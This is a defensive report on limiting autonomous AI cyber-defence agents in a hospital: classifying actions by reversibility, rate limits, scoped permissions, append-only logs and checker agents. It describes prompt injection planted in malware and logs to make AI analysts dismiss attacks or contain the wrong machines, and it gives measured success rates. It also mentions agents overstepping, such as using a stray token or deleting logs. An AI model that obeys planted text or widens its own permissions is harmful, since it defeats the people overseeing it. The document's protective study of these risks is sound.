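Even an agent that tests well should not take every action on its own judgement. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, offers a useful starting rule in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (May 2026): organisations should limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

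The same list calls for human approval of any "high impact or state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so a literal reading would rule out all containment without approval. The agency probably doesn't intend that, since it also suggests using AI to run several response playbooks at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. For recovery, it asks for approval of steps that are destructive or irreversible, such as rolling back data. The rule makes most sense if it exempts small changes that staff can undo. Each organisation still has to work out which of its actions qualify.

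### Who decides when the agent must ask

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, also from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval and never delegate this decision to the agent. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a server is compromised may be just as sure that the case is too urgent to wait for approval. An attacker who can mislead the agent about the server can probably mislead it about the urgency too.

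*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design that fits poorly with this advice. It has three tiers: lookups and triage run without human approval, reversible containment needs an analyst's countersignature, and severe or hard-to-reverse actions need approval from a named person. But the main agent assigns each action to a tier, partly based on the finding's severity and the system's confidence in it. The system logs the agent's reasons, so a reviewer could find a bad assignment later, perhaps after the action has caused harm.

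A safer arrangement lets the agent ask for approval when the rules don't require it, but never lets it skip approval when they do. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes the permitted actions as an "envelope" that an accountable person sets in advance, and holds that only a human may decide to change it. Any action that nobody has classified should require approval.

### Four questions about each action

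The organisation should first list every command that the agent's tools can issue, along with every kind of target. "Isolate" is one command, but isolating a laptop and isolating a server are different actions. Four questions then apply to each action, always on the assumption that it is a mistake:

1. Who is harmed?
2. How many people or services does it affect?
3. How soon can staff undo it, counting the time they need to notice?
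4. Does it destroy evidence that investigators would need?

The agent should ask for human approval if a wrong action could injure someone, destroy data or evidence, reveal confidential information, stop a service that many people depend on, or disable something that staff need to reverse the action. If none of these applies but a mistake could affect more than one person or device, the action can have a veto window. The agent can act alone when a mistake would affect only one person or device and staff can undo it quickly.

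The table applies this to the hospital group from the earlier cost example. The times are invented, and a real hospital should replace them with times from practice runs.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Time to undo | Evidence | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs and read alerts | None directly | Nothing to undo | Kept | Act alone: it changes nothing |
| Block one internet address for an hour | Staff who need that site | Under an hour, by itself | Kept | Act alone, except for addresses that clinical services use |
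| End a user's sessions and require a fresh sign-in with a second factor | One person, briefly | Minutes | Kept | Act alone: the real user can get straight back in |
| Isolate an office laptop for four hours | One employee | Minutes after someone decides | Kept | Act alone, up to a limit, if someone has confirmed the laptop's role |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | One employee, and any automatic job that runs under the account | Minutes after someone decides | Kept | Veto window: the agent may not know about the job |
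| Block selected connections to one domain controller | Some staff at one site may be unable to sign in | Minutes, if tested | Kept | Veto window: it affects a shared service, but only in part |
| Disable an administrator's account | IT staff, and everyone who needs their help | Hours, if no other administrator is available | Kept | Ask first: it may lock out the person who would undo it |
| Isolate a domain controller | Potentially everyone at a site | Hours | Kept | Ask first: it can stop sign-ins and block other repairs |
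| Send a suspicious file to an outside scanning service | Patients whose details are in the file | Never | Kept | Ask first: nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Stop or disconnect a medical device | A patient | Possibly never | May be lost | Ask first, and ask clinical staff |
| Wipe a computer, or delete files or logs | Anyone who needs the data | Hours with a separate copy, otherwise never | Destroyed | Ask first: it can also hide an intruder's tracks |

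A domain controller is a server that checks sign-ins for a site or a whole company.

Some actions in the strict rows have a milder alternative. If an administrator's account looks compromised, the agent can end the account's sessions at once and ask a person whether to disable it. The agent can also keep a file inside the hospital and send a scanning service only the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents.

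The destruction of evidence is easy to overlook because it disrupts nobody at the time. Isolating a laptop preserves its disk and memory for investigators, but restarting it clears the memory, which may hold the only traces of malware. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

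Veto windows should be used only for actions that the hospital could tolerate if nobody intervened, because the agent acts unless someone objects. They also delay the response. In a case that Microsoft published, Defender isolated a compromised computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first detection. A five-minute veto window would have more than tripled that time.

The table leaves out the probability that an attack is real. The agent must still meet the cost threshold for the device before it acts. But high confidence should not move an action into a looser class, because a deleted file is just as hard to restore whether the agent was 60% or 99% sure of the attack.

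Reasonable people will classify some actions differently. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 AI agent tools into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi later rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the original class and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it. A hospital should have the SOC and the department that uses the equipment classify each action independently, then discuss the differences.

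### When undoing an action is not enough

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it turns an error into a cost. That holds only if staff reverse the action before it does lasting harm. Reconnecting a computer doesn't give a patient the treatment they missed while it was offline. For practical purposes, an action is reversible only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to restore < time until lasting harm

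Suppose an AI agent wrongly disconnects a hospital computer from the network, and staff need 10 minutes to notice, 20 to reach someone who can judge the case, and 5 to restore the connection. Vendors usually describe only the last 5 minutes, but the computer is offline for all 35. An office worker would lose 35 minutes of work. If the computer is the only one that can release blood-test results, and a doctor needs a result within half an hour, the delay could injure a patient.

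Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A record of the previous state must exist, whoever is responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen the change or acted on it. Isolating a laptop can meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third if a nurse has already sent a patient elsewhere because the screen was blank.

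Restoring the old state can also destroy newer work. In one set of experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and restoring the original file erased the colleague's change every time. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the reversal would have passed a simple check.

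Security agents could do something similar with actions that expire, such as Microsoft's time-limited isolation. Suppose an agent disables an account for four hours, and after two hours an analyst confirms that a thief has the password. If the analyst assumes that the account will stay disabled, the thief can get back in when the restriction expires. Expiry should cancel only the agent's own restriction, and once an analyst confirms an attack, a restriction that a person controls should replace it.

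Some actions make others harder to undo. According to Microsoft, Defender disables an account held in a company's own directory by sending the command through a domain controller. Re-enabling the account presumably requires a working domain controller too. If an agent disables 20 accounts and then isolates the domain controllers, staff may be unable to re-enable the accounts until they reconnect the controllers.

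Waghmare and Sufi recommend approval for every change to access, credentials, availability or physical equipment. This is a sensible default for a general-purpose agent, but it would require a security agent to get approval before isolating even a spare laptop. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a live machine without approval if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it, which seems better for office laptops. Testing matters because the same command can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

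Ghanem's formal rule is looser than this example. It allows an urgent action to run without approval if the action is either easy to reverse or easy to verify independently. An agent could therefore permanently delete a file as long as another program also classified it as malicious. McAfee's software flagged svchost.exe because of faulty data, and a second scanner with the same data would have flagged it too. A security agent should be allowed to act without approval only when the action is easy to reverse, however good the verification.

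Combining reversibility and scale into one score causes a different problem. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that repairs failures in the servers behind online services. It calculates:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Here B is the action's simulated blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration, and r is how easily staff can undo this type of action, from 0 to 1. By default, GuardedAct acts without approval when the score is at least 0.6. Restarting a service has an r of only 0.10. If a restart would affect 10 services and the most disruptive alternative would affect 20, the score is 0.55 and a person reviews it. If someone adds an alternative that would affect 40 services, the score for the same restart rises to 0.775 and it runs automatically, even though it is no safer than before.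 Asking separate questions, any of which can block the action, avoids this problem because a good answer to one cannot compensate for a dangerous answer to another.

### Limits on the number and rate of actions

A hundred harmless isolations can add up to an outage. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates k laptops at once, and the help desk can check and release m of them a day. The last laptop comes back after k ÷ m days and the average one after half that time, so the total loss is:

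k × k ÷ (2m) = k² ÷ 2m laptop-days

If the help desk can release 40 laptops a day, wrongly isolating 40 loses the hospital 20 laptop-days of use. Wrongly isolating 200 loses it 500 laptop-days, 25 times as much for five times as many laptops. If the hospital is willing to lose at most 20 laptop-days to one error, the agent should never have more than 40 laptops isolated at a time.

That limit alone would let the agent isolate all 40 within seconds, before anyone had looked at the first. The hospital also needs a limit on speed:

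highest rate = mistakes the hospital can accept before someone notices ÷ time to notice

If an organization can accept 10 wrongly isolated laptops and its staff take half an hour to spot a bad pattern, the agent may isolate up to 20 laptops an hour. At that rate it could isolate 480 in a day, so it also needs a daily limit.

These limits have a serious drawback during a real attack. Ransomware that reaches 200 laptops in ten minutes looks much like a faulty detection on 200 laptops, and an agent that stops at a limit will leave most of the hospital's infected machines connected. When an agent reaches a limit, it should therefore immediately page a person, with the evidence and a prepared list of machines, so that the person can approve disconnecting them all in one decision.

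A limit on the number of actions also doesn't account for what is left running. If a site has two domain controllers, isolating one may cause little trouble, but the same command run on the second stops everyone from signing in. A better limit sets a minimum that must stay in service, such as one domain controller per site and half the computers on each ward. The agent has to check this minimum against the machines working at that moment, since one may already be down for maintenance.

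These limits must apply to all the hospital's agents combined. Otherwise, ten agents with a limit of 40 laptops each could together act on 400. Agents can also combine their actions to do something none could do alone, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out about multi-agent systems. For example, one might end a user's sessions while another changes the phone number for the user's two-factor login. The user would then be locked out, even though neither agent could disable an account.

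The limit on how many accounts an agent can disable needs to be especially low. daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* summarises a SANS Institute paper in which a researcher tricked Defender into disabling every account in a directory, including the administrators'. The limits must be enforced by software that the agent cannot change.

### Why industrial and medical systems need stricter classes

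Operational technology is the computing that controls physical equipment. It runs power stations and factories, and hospitals also use a lot of it, for example to control operating-theatre ventilation and vaccine refrigerators. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns of AI models that drift from the process they describe and of AI that bypasses safety procedures.

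The main difference from office computing is that the physical process continues after the agent cuts a connection. A vaccine refrigerator that loses its controller keeps warming, and reconnecting the controller doesn't restore spoiled vaccines. Operators may also be unable to monitor the equipment when they need to run it by hand. Undoing the action can take longer, because someone qualified may have to inspect a machine before anyone uses it again.

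Detection is also harder on such equipment, because the agent may have seen few attacks on it and few legitimate repairs. Ghanem would limit AI to advising on unusual behaviour in control systems where an attacker may have influenced the baseline for normal behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against poorly governed integrations that let AI start actions directly in operational or high-availability environments.

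Even if an agent may take an action alone on an office laptop, it should need approval to take the same action on any system that controls equipment or treats a patient. That approval must come from someone who knows how the system is being used. A SOC analyst can judge whether a device is compromised, but only someone on the ward knows whether a patient is attached to it.

If engineers have confirmed that the refrigerators run safely without the office network, the agent may still be able to cut the link to that network while leaving the controllers connected to each other. The hospital would have to test this first, since equipment that seems independent may rely on the office network for something as basic as the correct time.

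### What SENTINEL-RL and AgentSOC show

Two research systems from 2026 sort actions roughly by harm and reversibility, but they differ on disconnecting a computer, one of the most common actions. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes three tiers. The system gathers information on its own. It takes reversible containment steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second AI model, called a critic, has checked the reasoning. Disconnecting a computer requires a person, because the paper classes it as irreversible. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) instead ranks isolating a finance employee's workstation as the best response to a suspected password theft. It sends high-impact plans to analysts and runs the rest automatically.

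Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested detection on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include attacks by a red team. Precision was 0.91 and recall, the share of attacks found, was 0.87. These results are good, but they provide little evidence about the tiers. The trained part of the system chooses only between four kinds of lookup and ending the investigation with a verdict, so it never selects a containment action. The paper contains no results on wrong containments, on whether the agent's rollback scripts work, or on whether its simulated copy of the network predicts outages.

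The rules for the middle tier are also unclear. The researchers describe reversible containment as automatic, but elsewhere they write that the system cannot change any infrastructure without a person's approval. They report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval, but their breakdown of that time includes none for a person to read or approve anything. A language model takes 3.8 of those seconds to write the explanation.

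AgentSOC ranks possible responses with a formula:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the workstation scored 0.599, disabling the employee's account 0.498 and continued monitoring 0.105. The formula doesn't include reversibility or the chance that the alert is false. With these weights, an action that contained the attack equally well but had an impact of 1.0 would score 0.344, more than three times monitoring's score. AgentSOC's separate impact check should send such a plan to an analyst, so safety depends on the impact estimates, which Roy and Singh describe as simplified heuristics.

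The AgentSOC paper demonstrates the system on one incident in an invented network of 50 machines, and tests the responses only as a dry run. The process took about half a second. The paper does not measure how often the system would choose a wrong action. The system did consider a harmless explanation, a misconfiguration, but rejected it because its map of the network showed no service or scheduled task linked to the employee. A real hospital's records are often incomplete, and a missing entry would make the agent more confident in the cases where it should ask a person.

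Both papers offer useful designs, but neither gives hospitals evidence that its tiers would prevent harmful actions. The papers disagree about how to classify isolating a computer, which suggests that the action's class should depend on the particular machine and how well staff have tested restoring it.

### Whether exemptions protect the attacker

Attackers look for the systems an organisation is most reluctant to disconnect. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a manufacturer whose attackers used a compromised domain controller to try to spread Akira ransomware widely. If an agent is never allowed to act on a domain controller, an intruder who reaches one could work from it undisturbed, and might learn from the agent's behaviour which machines are exempt.

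The objection is strong against a rule that makes the agent ignore critical systems, but weaker against one that requires approval to isolate them. Under the second rule, the agent can still watch the domain controller, page a responder with the isolation ready to approve, and act on the surrounding machines. Ransomware on a domain controller does most of its damage by reaching other computers, which can refuse connections from the controller.

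Defender's partial containment of domain controllers narrows the gap further. According to AvivSharon's *Automatic attack disruption* (2025), it also covers the servers that assign network addresses and look up names. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, and an attacker may abuse a function that staff also need, so a customer should test how much still works under the restriction.

If the agent had full authority over critical systems, an intruder who fooled it could use it to shut down the hospital. Either policy leaves some risk, which depends heavily on how fast a person responds. A hospital that can reach a qualified responder within five minutes loses little by requiring approval. One that might take two hours on a Sunday night should focus on a tested, partial restriction that the agent can apply alone until someone responds.

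## Limiting what a mistaken or manipulated agent can do

A list of permitted actions limits what a security agent may do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will pick the right action or the right machine. An agent allowed to isolate any office laptop can still isolate the wrong one. An attacker may also try to cause such a mistake by putting text where the agent will read it.

### Evidence that the attacker helps to write

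Unlike much software, a security agent can't ignore text from strangers, because its job is to read what intruders leave behind. It has to read the phishing emails they send, and even the logs it reads contain many file names, commands and web addresses that intruders chose. A language model receives all this as text alongside its instructions, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart.

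Planted text can cause the agent to dismiss a real attack or to act against a harmless system, for example by disconnecting the computers on a hospital ward. Most of the controls in this section limit wrongful actions of the second kind. They do much less to prevent the agent from dismissing real attacks, because it doesn't need special permission to take no action.

So far, attackers seem mostly to want AI tools to dismiss their malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample containing text addressed to AI analysis tools. The attempt looked like an experiment and failed against some models. A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described Mac malware linked to North Korea that contained text meant to make an AI analyst abandon or refuse its work. Paganini (2026), in *macOS.Gaslight*, notes that scanners that inspect files without running them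 did not yet detect the malware.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), from the email security company Sublime, reports the same preference among attackers. Almost all the prompt injection the company finds in real attacks is an attempt to get a harmless verdict. But attackers have little else to gain from manipulating a tool that mainly judges emails. If an agent can disable accounts, they also have a reason to try to cause wrongful containment.

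### How often planted text works

OpenSec, the simulated attack in which models often contained the wrong machines, also tested whether planted text could manipulate them. Barnes counted a violation when an agent issued a command that included something, such as a machine name, found only in planted text. Crude attempts to override the agent's instructions worked in 0% to 7% of episodes, depending on the model. Text tailored to the situation worked in 15% to 25%, and more elaborate attempts in 0% to 10%.

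Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained of the four models about containment, but it still had a 20% violation rate when the planted text suited the situation. Such text can evidently influence where a model acts even if the model is reluctant to act. OpenSec's count also leaves out cases where planted text persuaded an agent to do nothing, because a violation requires the agent to issue a command.

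In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) come closer to measuring dismissal. They gave four models 64 manipulated cases for each of four tasks, which included rating an alert's severity and recommending a response. With no defence, the models rated severity wrongly in 27% to 56% of cases and failed at recommending a response in 6% to 13%.

Those figures overstate the effect of the manipulation, because the models also got some clean cases wrong. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares compared each case with its clean version and found that manipulation had turned a correct severity rating into a wrong one in 19% to 25% of cases. This range doesn't measure how often attacks would be dismissed, because any difference from the reference label counted as wrong. Even a "critical" attack rated "high" was marked wrong, though an analyst would probably still have looked at it.

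In security work, suspicious text is often evidence, so deleting it as a defence before the model reads it can make the model less accurate. In this test, deletion made severity ratings worse for all four models. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 53% to 73%, probably because the filter removed whole lines, including useful context. A broader filter did similar damage when the task was to list the web addresses and files that identify an attacker. The models found 62% to 99% of these without the filter and 51% to 75% with it.

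StateFence, the defence that Dai and Guerra-Manzanares propose, treats each task differently. For severity, fixed rules override the model's rating when certain combinations of evidence appear, which cut failures to between 5% and 13%. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of attack in the test, so this mostly shows that fixed rules are hard to manipulate when an attack fits a pattern they were written for. One of the rules can even lower a "critical" rating to "high". The result on less tidy public data is more informative. GPT-5.4 failed in 8.6% of cases with StateFence and 13.3% with the best general-purpose filter.

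StateFence also blocks containment unless the model cites at least two sources. The system that Vallabhaneni and colleagues built has a similar rule: the agent can't give a final verdict until it has gathered evidence from two distinct sources. This is an easy way to protect against a single planted email. But StateFence only counts the sources and doesn't check that they support the action, and an intruder who can send an email can often leave a log entry too. A hospital would do better to require at least one source that the suspected intruder could not have written, such as the network equipment's record of which machines a laptop contacted.

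### Letting the model choose but not command

Filters and evidence rules make it less likely that an attacker will mislead the model. A constrained-action design assumes that this will sometimes happen anyway and limits what the model can cause. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built and tested one. It works in six steps:

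1. A small program on each computer sends records to a central manager, which groups related events into an incident.
2. A filter reads the incident and looks for attempts to give the model instructions. The filter is itself a language model with a narrow task. If it finds an attempt, the main model never sees the text.
3. The main model analyses the incident and chooses an intent from a fixed list: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It also supplies the argument, such as which address to block. The filter then checks the reply for private data.
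4. Ordinary software checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. An address, for example, must be a properly written network address.
5. The manager inserts the argument into a template for Windows, macOS or Linux, which produces the actual command. It scans the result for forbidden programs and characters.
6. The program on the target computer runs the command, and the manager records the command, the model's reasons and the result.

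The model can only select an intent from a list and name a target, so an attacker who manipulates it can influence only those two choices. Planted text can't make it wipe a disk, for example, because the list contains no such intent. The manager also caps the number of commands in each cycle and makes the system wait before repeating an action on the same target.

The protection depends on which intents are on the list. This list includes deleting files, but a hospital adopting the design could remove that intent or require approval for it.

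### What the filter caught and missed

Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter on 200 adversarial inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines. They also tried running two less compute-intensive checks before it.

| Set-up | Adversarial inputs caught | Harmless lines blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the filter | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 0 of 1,000 | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 189 of 200 (94.5%) | 1 of 1,000 | 14.14 seconds |
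| Pattern check, then full filter | 190 of 200 (95.0%) | 1 of 1,000 | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model first, full filter only for what it flags | 116 of 200 (58.0%) | 0 of 1,000 | 0.18 seconds |

The full filter is slow because every input it lets through needs three model calls in a row. A blocked input takes only about half a second. Everything ran on one Apple computer, so faster hardware would shorten the delay. Letting a small model decide what to check recovers the lost time but loses more than half of the filter's improvement.

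The full filter missed 11 inputs, or 5.5%. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds. If each attempt independently had a 5.5% chance of getting through, 13 attempts would give a 52% chance of at least one success. However, the blocked attempts would also warn the defenders if someone was reviewing those attempts.

The test measured only whether each set-up recognised an input as an attack. An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the main model might ignore the text. The 25.0% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 75% would have made an unfiltered model do something harmful.

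The filter probably did better on these inputs than it would in real use. Koutidis and colleagues took all 200 from public collections of harmful requests for testing chatbots and embedded them in realistic log formats. Such requests stand out in a server log more than a false claim that a server is under maintenance, which is closer to the kind of text that worked best in OpenSec. They also did not test instructions spread over several log lines.

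When the filter in this design blocks an alert, it returns a standard refusal and the main model never analyses the incident. If nobody else reviews the alert, the filter has in effect dismissed it, as the attacker wanted. A blocked alert should go to a person at high priority, because ordinary software has little reason to contain instructions for an AI analyst.

### A valid command aimed at the wrong machine

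In a live test of the whole system, Koutidis and colleagues simulated three attacks that set off 54 alerts. The model proposed 41 actions, and the system held all of them for approval. During a password-guessing attack, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, correctly each time, even when one of the alerts contained planted instructions.

The model did worse on the other two attacks. When an intruder was running commands on a machine, it rightly chose to stop a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. When an intruder was using a stolen account, it proposed blocking the intruder's address four times and never proposed disabling the account. Overall, 36 of the 41 proposals (88%) were correct, but all 36 repeated the same decision in the only one of the three attacks that the model handled properly.

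Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained, which seems generous. The checking software would have rejected the wrong process only because the target had the wrong form. If the model had named another running process, the command would have passed. Blocking one address still lets the thief use the working password from another.

A valid address can still belong to the wrong machine. If the model asks to block the server that releases a hospital's blood-test results, the request has the right form, uses a permitted intent and produces a clean command. The software would also need to check the target against an inventory of what each machine does, and refuse any target that the inventory marks as protected or doesn't contain.

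Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system is best run with a person in the loop or with a delay. Their stated reason is that a 14-second filter is too slow for decisions such as whether to let a user sign in. This is a weak argument against automatic containment, because the system took 19 to 58 seconds to get from an alert to a proposed action, which is too slow for the fastest intruders on record but much faster than most intruders.

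The live test is a better reason to keep a person involved, because the model misjudged two of three attacks. A delay would have fixed either mistake only if someone had used it to check the target.

### PocketAgents: a typed boundary without a person

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a similar boundary on a simulated network and let the agents act without approval. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may run. A prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file describes the local network, including which services are normal there.

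The agent can read logs but cannot run commands. It must finish with a typed report, in which every required field holds the right kind of value. A fixed program then checks the report's form and whether the manifest permits the requested action. If both checks pass, the program carries out the action, which in these trials was always a network block.

Barbieri and colleagues ran 18 trials of a simulated attack modelled on a ransomware group. In 13 of them, the agent blocked the correct connection 26 to 76 seconds after it started work. The attack infected one computer in each of those trials and stole nothing. In the other five, it infected seven computers and stole four files.

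In four of the five failures, the agent investigated but did not end with a usable report, so the boundary stopped it from acting. In one trial, it wrote eight reports along the way but left out the final one, so the program did nothing. Rejecting an unclear report protects harmless systems, but during a real attack it has the same effect as dismissing the threat. A rejected report should prompt one quick retry and then page a person.

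Current models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six trials, while the much older GPT-4o mini succeeded in two. But each model had only three trials with each agent, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

PocketAgents provides good evidence that a strict boundary can work quickly enough to stop an attack. It provides almost no evidence about wrongful containment, because every trial contained a real attack and none contained planted text. Barbieri and colleagues also planned a third check, which compares the target with the records the agent read. They applied it only after the trials, and every blocked target passed. In live use, this check would catch a target the model had invented, but not a harmless machine that an attacker had mentioned in the logs.

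### Permissions that the agent cannot widen

A boundary in the agent's own software is of little use if the agent can find another way to act, as the coding agent at PocketOS did by using a stray access token it found. The systems that carry out the agent's commands should therefore enforce limits too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to isolate agents and give them only the permissions their approved tasks require.

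The hospital could give the agent an account that can isolate only machines in the office-laptop group. If planted text then leads the agent to try to isolate the blood-test server, the isolation service will reject the request, whether or not the model detects anything wrong. This protection works only if someone keeps the group accurate, because a clinical computer listed as an office laptop could still be isolated.

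Excess permissions are easy to miss because nothing goes wrong until someone uses them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an audit of an agent that checked customers' identities for a financial business. The agent had not misused any tool, but it had access to more tools than an individual case required, and the access review recorded no reason for this. A hospital could compare its agent's permissions with the tools the agent used in shadow mode, then remove any permissions that no one can justify.

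Each agent also needs its own identity. In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. If an agent uses an analyst's account, it gets all of the analyst's permissions, and staff cannot tell from the logs which of them acted. With a separate identity, staff can also suspend the agent without locking out the analyst.

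In an example from the same guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent overly broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. A security agent that follows instructions in a phishing email is also a confused deputy. Giving the agent a separate identity makes its actions traceable to it but doesn't reveal who manipulated it.

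Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing a credential only when the agent needs it. They also warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an approval can then remain in force after circumstances change. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, adds that operators should revoke these credentials when an agent misbehaves, but preserve its session for investigators.

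Making credentials expire does little by itself against a manipulated agent, which can request new ones. The service that issues credentials should therefore apply the organisation's limits. If the hospital allows 40 isolated laptops at a time, the service should refuse a credential for isolating a forty-first. But if the service fails, the agent can neither isolate laptops nor release them, so staff need another way to release them.

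An organisation can also separate reading from acting, which the agencies recommend in general terms. One agent reads emails and logs but has no containment tools, and it passes a short structured finding to a second agent that has them. This keeps the attacker's exact words from the second agent, but the attacker may still influence it because it relies on the first agent's conclusion. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares combined extraction, severity and response into one workflow, models handled only 58% of manipulated cases correctly from start to finish. StateFence raised this to 89%.

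### Logs that the agent cannot alter

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent read, what it requested and what happened. They cannot rely on the agent's account, which may be missing or wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs. In practice, the tool that carries out each action should record it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system logs the state of the network, the chosen action, the time and the version of the agent's decision software. Recording the version helps when a product has changed since the last incident.

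*SoK* recommends logs that only allow additions and that link each entry to the previous one. The link is a hash, a short code calculated from data in such a way that any change to the data produces a different code:

code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

If someone alters entry 5, its code changes, and so does every code after it. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so *SoK* also recommends storing the log on a different machine. Sending just the latest code to a separate system every minute would also help, because the intruder could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without causing a mismatch.

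A hash chain cannot reveal actions that nobody logged, so staff have to find them by comparing the log with other records, such as the directory's list of disabled accounts. The log also preserves any text an attacker planted, so an agent that reads the log during a later investigation needs the same protections as before.

### Using a second agent as a checker

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. They recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person as well as the agents approve high-stakes ones. As with paired detectors, a second agent helps less the more often both make the same mistake.

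Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the calculation. Suppose two models judge claims that are all false, such as "this laptop is compromised" when it isn't. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

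The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same cases are hard for each model. The table uses average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family and from different families, but the error rates are invented.

| Checker, when the first agent is wrong 10% of the time | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
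|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, with unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, from a different family | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Wrong 5% of the time, from the same family | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Buying the checker from another developer helps a little, but in this example a more accurate checker from the same family helps more. Measurements also suggest that using different families has little benefit. Across 15 models, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. By a second measure, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. These numbers come from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity as the models judged factual statements, so they are only a rough guide to how two security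 agents would behave.

Adding more checkers brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

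By this measure, nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes and two to about 1.4, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People disagreed about many of Kohli's examples, so the models may agree on wrong answers less often when the evidence is clear.

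Better models may not solve the problem of an agent and its checker making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a checker of similar quality may miss a larger share of them.

None of these studies included an attacker, who would make the problem worse. Two models might misread a random log entry for different reasons, but an attacker can look for text that misleads both. A checker that reads the same phishing email as the first agent is exposed to the same manipulative text. Requiring two agents to agree also means that either one can wrongly block containment. If each dismisses 10% of real attacks and their errors are unrelated, 19% of real attacks would go uncontained.

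The checker is more useful if it uses different evidence from the agent. It could receive only the proposed action and target, then look up the machine's role, its owner and how many similar machines are already offline. An ordinary program can do most of this. Because the program never processes the attacker's text, an attacker can't use an email or a log entry to make it approve isolating the blood-test server.

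## Keeping human oversight effective when the agent acts in seconds

A person can find out things that no checking program has on record, for example by ringing a ward to ask whether anyone is using a computer. Human oversight is therefore valuable for actions the hospital has decided not to leave to the agent. It works only if the person checks each request, and people who approve many requests in a row tend to stop checking.

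### Four forms of oversight

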